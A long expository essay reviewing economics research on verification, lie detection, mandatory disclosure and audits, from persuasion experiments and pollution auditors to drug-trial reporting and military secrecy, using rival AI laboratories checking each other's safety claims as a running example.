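Senders who controlled the evidence showed their higher card 96% of the time, while receivers who controlled it looked at the higher claim only 65% of the time, more like an auditor making spot checks. Receivers caught a lie in 30% of the hands that senders claimed were good, and they almost always rejected a hand after catching one. But when the card matched the claim, they were often too trusting and accepted hands with quite low cards.

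Receivers did about equally well overall whether they or the sender chose the card, but the choice affected which bad hands got through. Bad hands with one strong card got through 68% of the time when the sender chose and 44% when the receiver did. Weaker bad hands got through 14% of the time when the sender chose and 23% when the receiver did.

Burdea and colleagues warn that this result may not hold outside their setting. In their games somebody always had to reveal exactly one card, so a sender couldn't stay silent. Checking the card was also free, so the experiment doesn't test whether cheaper checks reduce lying. When a claim has dozens of parts, a sender who picks the evidence could probably hide many bad ones.

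### Checks that sometimes miss

A check can also cover the whole claim but miss some lies. Suppose B's experiment exposes only half of false warnings and never mistakes a true warning for a false one. In the checking game, A still mixes lying with honesty only when a lie has a 40% chance of exposure, so B must now check 80% of warnings. Each check is also less likely to save B anything, so checking is worthwhile only if A lies more often. At a cost of 1 per check, A lies in a quarter of the cases where it found nothing, and 20% of warnings are false.

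If the experiment exposed fewer than 40% of lies, B couldn't deter A even by checking every warning. A would lie every time.

Better detection reduces lying in the checking game. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) finds that better detection increases lying in a model where detection is automatic and the sender commits in advance to how often it will lie. The receiver knows this rate when she hears the message.

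In an experiment in Samad and Rentschler's *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, a computer draws one ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red.

Without detection, the sender's best strategy is to say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. Half of all "red" messages are then true, which is just enough for the receiver to act on them. Suppose a device flags a quarter of false messages. If the sender doesn't change his strategy, more than half of the unflagged "red" messages are true, so he can lie more often. He can say "red" for two-thirds of blue balls, which leaves the receiver no better off than before. If the device flags half of false messages, he can say "red" every time. If it flags more than half, he can't fully offset the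 detection by lying more.

Samad and Rentschler tested this with 240 students at Utah State University, split into four groups of 60. The device flagged none of the false messages in one group, and 25%, 50% and 75% of them in the other three. Each student played 20 paid rounds, always in the same role. Senders did not lie more often as the device got better, so it did help receivers. Samad and Rentschler suggest that senders disliked lying, or weren't sophisticated enough to see how much more they could get away with.

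But the senders didn't lie any less either. Rentschler and Samad found something similar in another of their experiments, described in *Reducing misinformation on social media* (2026). Senders, playing news firms, paid for accuracy of between 50% and 100%. A fact-checker deleted a quarter of false messages and made the sender choose an accuracy again. This improved the messages that reached receivers, but senders did not pay for more accuracy than they had without the fact-checker. They paid for much more when a second sender competed for the receiver's approval.

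In these experiments, imperfect checks mostly removed false messages after senders had produced them. They may deter more lies when the two sides want some of the same things. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) finds that when the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide, even a detector that catches fewer than half of lies can make full honesty an equilibrium. Two laboratories that both fear an accident are closer to this case, but B may not know whether A shares that fear. In *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023), the receiver is unsure about the sender's motives as well as the facts. A hostile sender can then say what a friendly one would say if the facts were different, and the receiver may never work out which kind she faces, however many messages she hears.

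### When exaggeration is costly in itself

In most of these models, senders lose nothing by lying unless they are caught. Real people often seem to dislike lying anyway. About a fifth of Burdea and colleagues' senders with bad hands admitted it, even though this almost guaranteed rejection. Their honesty may have been partly strategic, since Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don’t People Lie More*, find that people wrongly believe the truth is more persuasive than a lie.

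Barton studies senders who care almost entirely about what the receiver does, whatever the facts, and finds that a small aversion to lying can sustain communication that would otherwise break down. With more than two possible states of the world, however, this works only for simple patterns of lying.

A sender could be penalized for saying something untrue or for leaving the receiver with a false belief. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) shows that these penalties have opposite effects. Suppose the rules require A to report a standard test score for the danger of a system, and A knows by how much the score overstates or understates the danger in this case. A wants B to think the danger is high. A is penalized for departing from the score and for any error in B's resulting estimate. The first penalty grows with the square of the departure, and the second with the square of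 B's error.

If A is penalized only for departing from the score, A adds the same amount to every score. B expects this and subtracts that amount, so B isn't misled. But A can't stop exaggerating, because B would subtract the same amount from an honest report. A larger penalty reduces the exaggeration but gives B no new information, because the report still contains all of the test's error.

If misleading B also hurts A, A has a reason to correct the score when it knows the test is wrong. The table applies Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas to a case where A knows the danger exactly, and the danger and the test error vary equally.

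| Weight on departing from the score | Weight on misleading B | Average exaggeration | Share of B's initial uncertainty (variance) that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% |

B learns the most when A faces a heavy penalty for misleading B and a light one for departing from the score, even though A also exaggerates the most then. A heavier penalty for departing from the score makes A's reports look more honest, but A then passes on more of the test's error. So B shouldn't judge a system of checks only by how closely A's statements match the score.

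It is harder to penalise A for misleading B than for misreporting a score, because someone has to work out what B believed and why. Bertomeu and Cheynel point out that common goals can substitute for a formal penalty. A shared danger might deter A from misleading B, though A may still think a decisive lead is worth the risk.

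## When easier checking leads the sender to disclose less

In the checking game, easier checking makes laboratory A lie less. But A also decides how much evidence to gather and publish, and it may publish less if laboratory B can easily find out the truth on its own. B can then know less than it would if checking were harder.

### Letting the receiver find out

*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies a sender that pays for the evidence it publishes. Suppose A wants B to slow down whether or not the research is dangerous. A designs a study and commits to publishing the results, whatever they are. B sees the results and can then pay for a check, which always reveals whether the research is dangerous. B loses 1 if it slows down when the research is safe or carries on when the research is dangerous, so it slows down if it thinks danger is at least 50%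 likely. The cost of a check is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. B knows the cost before deciding whether to check, but A doesn't.

Suppose B's estimate is 40% and A publishes nothing. Without a check, B would carry on and lose 0.4 on average, so a check is worth 0.4 to B. B checks in the 40% of cases where checking costs less than that. B finds a danger in 40% of these checks and so slows down in 16% of all cases, while A has spent nothing. If checks cost half as much, B would check twice as often and slow down in 32% of cases.

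Checks help A here because B would otherwise have carried on. They hurt A when its study has already convinced B to slow down, because B may then find that it needn't. Which effect matters more depends on what the study costs. The study costs A κ times the variance of B's estimate after the study, so a study that moves B's estimate further costs more. Lukyanov and Safaryan find that cheaper checks sometimes make A's study more informative, and never less, when κ is below 2, and sometimes make it less informative, and never more, when κ is above 2.

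The table applies their formulas to 100 cases, before and after the cost of a check halves. A gets 1 for each case in which B slows down, minus the cost of A's study. B's loss includes its mistakes and its spending on checks.

| Dangerous cases | Cost of evidence (κ) | Cost of a check | B's estimate after A's study | Cases where B slows down | A's payoff | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
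| 20 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0% or 50% | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0% or 71% | 23 | 23 | 6 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% or 50% | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 20% (no study) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 40 | 13.5 | 0 to 1 | 30% or 50% | 42 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| 40 | 13.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 40% (no study) | 32 | 32 | 24 |

When evidence is free to produce, A responds to easier checking with a more convincing study, so that B is less likely to check and change its mind. B gains a lot from this.

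When κ is 2.5, both laboratories lose from cheaper checks. At the original cost, A's study shows that 60 of the 80 safe cases are safe and leaves B believing that each of the other 40 cases has a 50% chance of being safe. B checks half of those 40, finds that 10 are safe, and slows down in the remaining 30. If checks cost half as much, B would check all 40 and slow down only in the 20 dangerous ones. After paying 15 for the study, A would be left with 5, so it publishes nothing and gets 8 instead. B then makes 40 checks instead of 20 but learns the truth in only 40 cases, down from 80.

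In the last pair of rows, evidence is so expensive that A gains by dropping its study and leaving the checking to B. B gains too, because its checks now reveal the truth in 80 cases instead of 40.

The boundary at κ = 2 applies only if every receiver needs the same degree of certainty to act. If receivers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, checks create as many acceptances as they prevent, and A never publishes costly evidence. For some distributions between these two cases, easier checks raise disclosure when evidence costs little, lower it at moderate costs, and can raise it again at high costs. The result in which everyone loses is more robust. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that it occurs over some range of costs for any starting estimate below 50%, even if receivers' thresholds differ slightly.

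A sender that already has its evidence, and makes no commitment to publish, can respond in a similar way. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that a sender who pays to disclose will disclose less when the receiver has another source of information. In the simple disclosure model from earlier, values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure costs 0.1, and senders below 0.2 stay silent. Now suppose the receiver also has a free check that reveals the value with probability d. A silent sender at the cutoff T gets its true value if the check works and T/2 if it doesn't, so

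T − c = dT + (1 − d)T/2, which gives T = 2c/(1 − d)

A check that works half the time doubles the cutoff to 0.4. One that works 80% of the time raises it to 1, so nobody discloses. The receiver has to guess in 20% of cases with either check or with none, but its average error in those cases rises from 0.05 with no check to 0.1 with the first check and 0.25 with the second. Once nobody discloses, improving the check helps the receiver, because disclosure can't fall any further. But the check would have to work more than 96% of the time for the receiver's average error over all cases to be smaller than with no check.

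The sender discloses less because a sender at the cutoff between disclosing and staying silent has better news than the receiver infers from silence. It expects any outside information to correct the receiver's estimate in its favour, so it has less reason to pay to disclose. Kartik and colleagues find that this can leave the receiver worse off even if the extra source is a second sender who wants the opposite decision.

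### Outside information that makes silence look better

Outside information can also reduce disclosure when disclosing is free, if receivers aren't sceptical enough about silence. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, receivers without feedback guessed about 2.25 when a sender withheld a number from 1 to 5. Senders wanted high guesses, so a sender with a 3 did better to show it. But if receivers also saw a rough public signal pointing to a 4, and so guessed 3.2 after silence, that sender would hide the 3. When the hidden number was a 2, the receiver's guess would be off by 1.2 instead of 0.25.

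*When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) models this effect and tests it in a laboratory experiment that varies how closely the public signal tracks the sender's information. As the signal became more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers who saw no disclosure raised their guesses towards the signal. The signal could leave receivers less informed than they would have been without it.

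The loss is greatest when the signal is moderately accurate. If the signal is almost pure noise, receivers have no reason to raise their guesses after silence, so senders behave as before. If it is very accurate, receivers don't need the senders' evidence. A moderately accurate signal changes how receivers interpret silence but is too noisy to replace the evidence that senders now withhold.

The effect requires receivers to be partly naive. If they were fully sceptical and knew that the sender had evidence, they would assume the worst about anything withheld, and the usual unravelling would lead the sender to disclose, however good the public signal looked. So if an outside test suggests that A's system is safe, a regulator should still ask why A hasn't published its own results.

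### Learning only enough to persuade

A can also influence B by choosing what to find out. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender that investigates in secret and at no cost, and whose findings limit what it can say. Suppose both sides initially think there is a 25% chance of danger. A gets a payoff of 1 if B's estimate reaches 40%, because B then slows down a little, and 3 if it reaches 80%, because B then stops.

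If B can verify only conclusive proof, A has to learn the truth to have any influence. A proves a danger in 25 of 100 cases and gets 75. B also learns the truth every time, because A's silence now means the research is safe.

If B can also verify evidence that makes danger 90% likely, A stops investigating once it has evidence that strong. A can show such evidence in about 28 cases, including 3 where the research is safe, and it gets 83. If B can verify evidence of any strength, A stops investigating at 80%. A can then persuade B to stop in about 31 cases, including 6 where the research is safe, and it gets 94. B becomes less well informed each time it gets better at verifying A's evidence.

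In all of these cases, B learns everything A has learned, and A benefits only from what it chose not to find out.

More verification can also have the opposite effect, depending on what B can already verify. Suppose B can verify only that danger is at least 50% likely. A might like to show evidence that it is 80% likely, but B couldn't distinguish this from evidence that it is 50% likely. Because A could secretly settle for the weaker evidence and show it more often, B believes the danger is no more than 50% likely, so A stops investigating at 50%. If B could also verify evidence that danger is 90% likely, A would investigate further, and both would gain.

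Escudé finds that a receiver who wants full information does best when it can verify only conclusive proof, because the sender can always obtain such proof freely. If the sender could get only suggestive evidence of a danger, a receiver that accepted only proof would learn nothing from that evidence.

### When several receivers could check

If several laboratories can check A's claim, each may leave the work to the others. Lukyanov and Safaryan note that Levkun's *Communication with strategic fact-checking* (2025) studies such free-riding among fact-checkers. In their own model, the receivers do the checking, and each finding reaches all the other receivers with some probability.

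Suppose B and a third laboratory, C, would each check A's claim 80% of the time if they worked alone. If they always share their findings, each checks only 44% of the time and learns the truth 69% of the time. If each would have checked 40% of the time alone, sharing lowers that to 29% but raises each one's chance of learning the truth to 49%. With two receivers, always sharing makes them less informed on average only if each would have checked more than about 62% of the time alone.

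Even then, B and C are better off on average, because they save more on checks than they lose through mistakes. Sharing and cheaper checks may also affect A differently. Lukyanov and Safaryan find cases in which the sender publishes less when checks get cheaper but more when there is a little sharing.

As the audience grows very large, the sender eventually publishes nothing, yet each receiver almost always learns the truth from somebody's check. But in this model a receiver can't choose whether its finding reaches the others. If B had that choice and discovered that A's warning was false, it might prefer to let C go on believing the warning.

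### When easier checks lead to more disclosure

In other models, the sender discloses more so that the receiver won't bother to check. *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) gives the example of an online platform that earns a commission on a product priced at 0.6. The product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If customers can't check it, the platform recommends everything above 0.2. The average recommended product is then worth 0.6, so customers buy but gain nothing.

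Now suppose a customer can pay 0.01 for a check that reveals the quality 90% of the time. The platform recommends only products with quality above 0.34, and tells customers to buy immediately if the quality is between 0.50 and 0.92. Customers check the other recommended products. Their average gain rises from 0 to 0.0755, while the chance of a sale falls from 80% to about 52%. If customers instead learned the quality automatically 90% of the time, the platform would keep its cutoff at 0.2. It raises the cutoff only because a better recommendation can persuade customers not to check.

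Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, let the receiver buy any amount of information. The sender pays nothing for the evidence it provides, so it can supply whatever the receiver would otherwise have bought, and in equilibrium she buys none. With a yes-or-no question and two possible actions, cheaper information never hurts the receiver where persuasion benefits the sender, because the sender must provide more convincing evidence to stop her looking further. The sender never gains from cheaper information. Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh also find that the receiver is better off with costly checks than without them.

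The result can change when the receiver has more than two options. In another example from Matysková and Montes, the sender wants a moderate response, but the receiver would choose an extreme one if she were sure of the facts, so he keeps her somewhat unsure. When information gets cheaper, he has to leave her even less sure, because a receiver who was close to certain would now pay to learn the facts. This makes her worse off. Once information is cheap enough, he can no longer prevent the extreme response and tells her everything.

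Many of the models in which easier checks help differ from those in which they hurt in whether the sender loses anything by disclosing evidence. If it loses nothing, it can provide enough evidence to head off a check. Otherwise, it may avoid the loss by disclosing less and relying on what the receiver finds. A loses something by showing B evidence about A's systems if the evidence also reveals how those systems work, so easier checks may well lead A to show B less.

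A penalty for hiding evidence can reverse the effect. In Dye's model, where disclosure is free but the receiver doesn't know whether the sender has evidence, Kartik and colleagues' argument implies that a check leaves the cutoff unchanged. If half of senders have evidence, 41% of those who have it hide it, with or without the check. With a penalty of 0.1 for hiding evidence, 32% hide it when there is no check, and 23% do when there is a check that works half the time. The penalty means that a sender at the cutoff has worse news than the receiver infers from its silence, so it expects a check to lower the receiver's estimate. B can't fine A for staying silent, but Kartik and colleagues treat the risk of exposure by a whistleblower as the same kind of penalty.

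## Audits and mandatory disclosure in markets

A government, unlike a rival, can fine a company for withholding information. It can also make companies publish their test results or submit to an outside auditor. Governments have tried such rules on factories, restaurants and drug companies, with widely varying results.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

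Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They randomly chose 233 plants where they would change the auditors' incentives and left the other 240 under the old system. Each of the 233 got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund whatever the report said. Engineers then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

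Engineers took independent measurements at plants under the old system too. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they became more honest only where the new rules applied. The old rules, and not just a few dishonest auditors, therefore caused the false reports. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

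In the checking game, B was tempted to stop checking once A became honest. The engineers in Gujarat worked to a fixed schedule, so they kept checking even when most reports were accurate. Random assignment and central payment also removed most of what an auditor could gain by lying. But Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how well any one would have worked alone.

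### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Before 1998, Los Angeles County already inspected restaurants, but customers rarely saw the results, and inspectors couldn't punish a restaurant that scored above 60. Only a quarter of restaurants had the equivalent of an A. In 1998 the county introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants, inspection scores rose by about 5%, restaurants' revenue began to depend on their grades, and 20% fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses.

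The hospital figure was especially important because it didn't depend on the inspectors. Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, since losing a few points might now drive away a restaurant's customers. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, cites some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time. It also describes Daniel Ho's findings of grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

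*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) later challenged the hospital figure. It points out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues tested those counties as if they had introduced cards too, they found the same "effect". An earlier version of the paper adds that a few outbreaks cause most hospitalizations, so a short run of data can easily produce a false positive, and methods that avoid this problem are too weak to detect even quite large effects. These data therefore can't show whether grading reduced illness in Los Angeles.

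In a reply, Jin and Leslie stood by their conclusion but narrowed it. Hospitalizations in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of the south. One explanation they offer is that the cards also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the effect disappears once the data include two earlier years, which cover the outbreak's peak in 1994. They add that if the cards did help the neighbours, the original comparison with the rest of California was unsound anyway. The critics' argument seems stronger, since the end of an outbreak explains the fall in counties that had no new cards.

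Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a later study by Firestone and Hedberg, which found that New York City's salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city adopted letter grades. This study too compares places that may have differed in other ways.

Customers probably do see more grades when the cards are compulsory. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary cards in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of subsequent inspections led to a grade being posted online. The cleanest A-grade restaurants posted their grades less often than other A-grade ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. If unravelling had been complete, only restaurants with the worst grade would have withheld it.

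### Drug trials that go unreported

Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to post their results in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completing them. Sponsors also have to register most trials at the start, so outsiders can see which trials have no posted results. In Dye's model, a register like this should make silence harder to excuse.

Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, studied whether competition makes drug companies less willing to report trial results. Crowded and quiet markets differ in more than competition, so Kao used the dates on which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved important new drugs from competitors. A company may know that a rival's drug is coming, but it can't predict exactly when the FDA will approve it. Kao compared how reporting changed for diseases with and without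 a new approval, and found that a competitor's approval made a company 13% less likely to report its results.

In an earlier version, *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (2022), Kao found little sign that competition had this effect by changing which drugs companies developed rather than by making them more secretive. Competition reduced reporting for both stronger and weaker projects, and more for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. Companies that did report took longer, partly to protect future patents. They also became less likely to design trials that would produce information useful to rivals. Kao estimates that without the effect of competition, sponsors would have reported the results of another 1,374 trials.

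Kao gives the example of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which 80 million patients were using when Merck withdrew it because of its effects on the heart. Merck had found years earlier that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. It later emerged that the company had held back trial findings because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Pfizer's competing drug, Celebrex.

The overall reporting record is poor. Kao cites a 2011 analysis in which only 22% of trials had reported results two years after completion. Of the more than 147,000 trials in Kao's own sample, only 30% reported within two years, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Drug companies' reporting rates were about 25% lower than those of public sponsors. Not every missing result was a violation, because the law exempts some trials and gives others up to two more years. But enforcement was weak. The FDA can seek fines for missing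 results, yet it didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that companies disclosed more results, and sooner, after a 2017 FDA rule tightened reporting requirements, though trials also took longer to complete.

### Overstating to investors and hiding from rivals

Competition made drug companies report less, but it can also make companies exaggerate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has warned companies against "AI washing", which means overstating their investments in AI. A company worried about competitors might instead understate its investments, which researchers call "AI hushing".

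*Caught up in the AI rat race* tests which of these happens when a company's peers advance technologically. Each year, the study sorts companies into tenths by how much they report having invested in AI, and again by how much they actually invested. A company in the eighth tenth for claims and the fifth for investment has overstated its position by three places. Because pressure from peers may depend on a company's own plans, the study uses increases in pressure that came from outside sources, namely state tax credits for research and breakthroughs in AI.

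On average, this pressure led companies to overstate their AI investments. The effect was strongest among companies that stood to gain more from investors, sought a strategic advantage over competitors, or were overstating opportunistically. The pressure did not lead companies with strong reasons to keep information from competitors to overstate, though this doesn't mean they understated their investments.

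Rankings can't reveal exaggeration that all companies share equally, because the order would stay the same if every company doubled its claims. The study did find, however, that companies that overstated their AI investments because of peer pressure attracted more capital than those that reported accurately, even though they ran less efficiently and were marginally less innovative in AI. Investors evidently didn't discount the claims enough. An auditor with access to the companies' accounts could have checked how much they had spent.

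In *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, Wagner, Akyildirim and colleagues (2026) studied 53 countries that, at different times, began requiring companies to report on their environmental and social conduct. Outside monitors identified more misleading statements after the rules came in, especially where scrutiny was stronger and among larger companies. This pattern suggests that the rules made misleading statements easier to catch, so the increase does not necessarily mean that companies were lying more.

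### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A company can avoid disclosing bad news by never looking for it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded, paradoxically, that a seller will test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory.

A simplified version of the model in Polinsky and Shavell (2010), *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, shows why. Suppose many companies each sell a different product, which costs nothing to make. Each company has 100 potential customers, who value its product at anything from $0 to $100. Each product is equally likely to be harmless or to do $80 of harm to each buyer, and the company doesn't have to compensate them. Only a test can show whether a product is harmful.

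If customers expect harm of h, the company's most profitable price is (100 − h)/2, which gives a profit of (100 − h)²/4. The profit is $2,500 if customers know the product is harmless, $100 if they know it is harmful, and $900 if they know nobody has tested it, because they then expect harm of $40.

If a company must disclose its test results, testing brings a profit of $2,500 or $100 with equal probability, for an average of $1,300. A company that hasn't tested can say so and be believed, and it earns $900. It will therefore test only if the test costs less than $400.

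Without the duty, customers can't distinguish a company that hasn't tested from one that is hiding a bad result. If customers think every company tests, one that stays silent makes only $100, so a company will pay up to $1,200 for a test. Even if customers think no company tests, a company will pay up to $800, because it can hide a bad result and still make $900.

The table shows the average benefit to a company and its customers together, after the cost of testing.

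| Cost of a test | Companies that test under a duty | Total benefit under a duty | Companies that test without a duty | Total benefit without a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | None | $1,350 | All | $1,450 |
| $700 | None | $1,350 | All | $1,250 |
| $300 for half of companies, $2,000 for the rest | Half | $1,500 | Half | $1,400 |

When a test costs $500 and companies have a duty to disclose the results, none of them tests, so customers learn nothing. Without the duty, every company tests and customers learn every result through unravelling. The companies would prefer the duty because it would leave them with $900 each, instead of $800 after paying for the test.

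At $700, the test costs more than the information is worth, and companies pay for it only to avoid suspicion. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found this kind of overspending under voluntary disclosure and concluded that sellers should have to disclose. But Shavell thought buyers might need the right to stay silent, because a mining company wouldn't pay to survey land if it had to tell the owner about any gold before making an offer.

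In the last row, the duty to disclose works as its supporters intend. Half of the companies can't afford to test, so without the duty, companies with bad results can withhold them and pass for companies that didn't test.

The case for a duty to disclose also depends on what sellers know before they test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome if sellers start out knowing more than buyers. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result if companies must compensate customers for all harm, because customers then have no reason to care about the risk.

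A government could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure, but it would have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but don't have to test them for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last.

In the example, customers can't see whether a company has tested. If they could, an untested company would make $900 with or without a duty to disclose, so it would never pay more than $400 for a test. *Product Liability, Harm Level Correlation, and Incentives to Acquire and Disclose Product Risk Information* (Schulte, 2026) finds that visible testing can reverse the usual result. A company may search for risks less hard than it would under a duty to disclose, because the harder customers see it search, the worse its silence appears.

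Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* finds that a seller who fears a whistleblower may test too little, because results can't leak if the seller never runs the test.

Penalizing sellers for withholding bad news can make them disclose less. *Damages and Materiality (2024)* discusses a 2017 model by Dye in which a seller who hides bad news may have to pay damages to the buyer. In this model, sellers disclose less when damages are higher or when an auditor is more likely to detect that they withheld news. Buyers will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing because the possible damages insure them, which a fine paid to the government would not do. Schantl and Wagenhofer showed in 2024 that higher damages don't reduce disclosure if the harm to the seller's reputation outweighs this insurance effect.

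Schulte also considers what a company wants its competitors to know. When companies must fully compensate their customers, a company reveals that its product is safe if its risks are largely unrelated to its competitors' risks, and that its product is dangerous if the risks are closely related. This is probably because competitors who learn they face the same danger expect higher costs and compete less fiercely. Laboratory A might likewise publicise dangers that B's systems share and say less about those found only in its own.

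There is less evidence on how these incentives work in practice. In 2019 the FDA released 6 million previously withheld reports of problems with medical devices. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because companies learned about their competitors' products rather than because they could no longer hide problems with their own.

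### What made outside checks informative

The auditors in Gujarat became more honest when the plants no longer chose or paid them and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. Restaurant inspectors didn't depend on restaurants for their fees, yet their grades drifted upwards in San Diego and varied from one inspector to another in New York. An independent checker may still be lenient or careless, so somebody has to check their work. This is easier when a second engineer can repeat the measurement, as with soot in a chimney, than when the claim depends on an inspector's judgement of a kitchen.

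Who chooses the test also matters. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019) that when sellers choose, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A regulator could make certificates more informative and reduce wasteful spending on tests by raising the standard for passing.

A report has more effect when it reaches somebody who will act on it. Pollution audits went to a regulator with power over the plants, and restaurants displayed hygiene grades in the window, where customers could see them before ordering. Anyone who searched the register could see which drug trials had missing results, but for years sponsors had little to fear from not reporting them.

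Two rival laboratories could copy some of this by paying equally into a fund, letting a third party assign the auditors, and having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. They would find it harder to agree on what the auditors would be allowed to see. An auditor has to enter a plant to measure its chimney emissions, and an auditor inside one laboratory might see a lot that its rival would like to know.

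## What inspection gives away: military secrecy and arms control

A government that lets foreign inspectors into its military bases takes a bigger risk than a company that lets in an auditor, because an enemy could use what the inspectors see to win a war. This risk helps explain why states often fight or arm instead of showing each other the facts and settling.

In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and there should therefore be some settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two states, North and South, both claim territory worth 100. North would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to North and 30 to South on average, so both would do better with any division that gives North between 50 and 70.

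One of Fearon's answers is that states know more about their own strength than their opponents do, and have reasons to misrepresent it. North would claim to be strong whether or not it was, so South may not believe it and may offer too little. If that were the whole problem, a strong North could solve it by showing South its army. South would infer that a North with nothing to show was weak, and would know what to offer in either case.

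Armies do sometimes let an enemy inspect their forces. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, describes a case from the American Civil War. In September 1862 a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded the surrender of John Wilder, who commanded the small Union garrison there. Wilder had already rejected similar demands and beaten off an attack, so he asked to see the army for himself. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered without another battle.

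The Confederates lost little by showing Wilder their army because he had too few men to act on what he saw, but other strong states have more to lose by revealing their forces.

### Strength that is worth more hidden

Suppose North and South are disputing a prize worth 100, and North has a secret plan of attack that would succeed 80% of the time if South prepared for an ordinary attack, but only 60% of the time if South knew the plan. If North reveals the plan and the two sides split the savings from avoiding war equally, North gets 60. If North hides the plan and attacks, it gets 80 on average, minus the 10 it loses by fighting, or 70. North therefore prefers war, even though it could prove its strength for free. It can't ask for 70 in return for revealing the plan, because the plan is worth less once South knows it.

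Lindsey argues that the United States faced this choice before the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq and the United States both expected a direct assault on Iraqi-occupied Kuwait to cause heavy American casualties, which American planners put at 10,000. The planners expected only 3,000 to 5,000 casualties from an alternative, a "left hook" through the desert to the west. They could easily have shown Iraq that this route was possible, since most of the American forces' satellite navigation receivers were commercial models and Iraq could have sent a few vehicles to test the desert. But Iraq could then have moved its best troops, which were stationed in Kuwait.

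In Lindsey's model, North's willingness to fight doesn't reveal to South that North has a secret plan, because weak states sometimes fight too. They hope the enemy will waste forces guarding against an attack they can't make. In 1756 France pretended to be preparing to invade England, though it had no troop transports in its Channel ports. Britain overestimated French strength, so it kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and sent a weakened squadron to the Mediterranean too late to stop France from taking Minorca.

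These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Iraq might have stayed in Kuwait even if it had known about the left hook. But the cases do show why a state with excellent evidence of its strength might keep that evidence secret.

### Weakness that doubt protects

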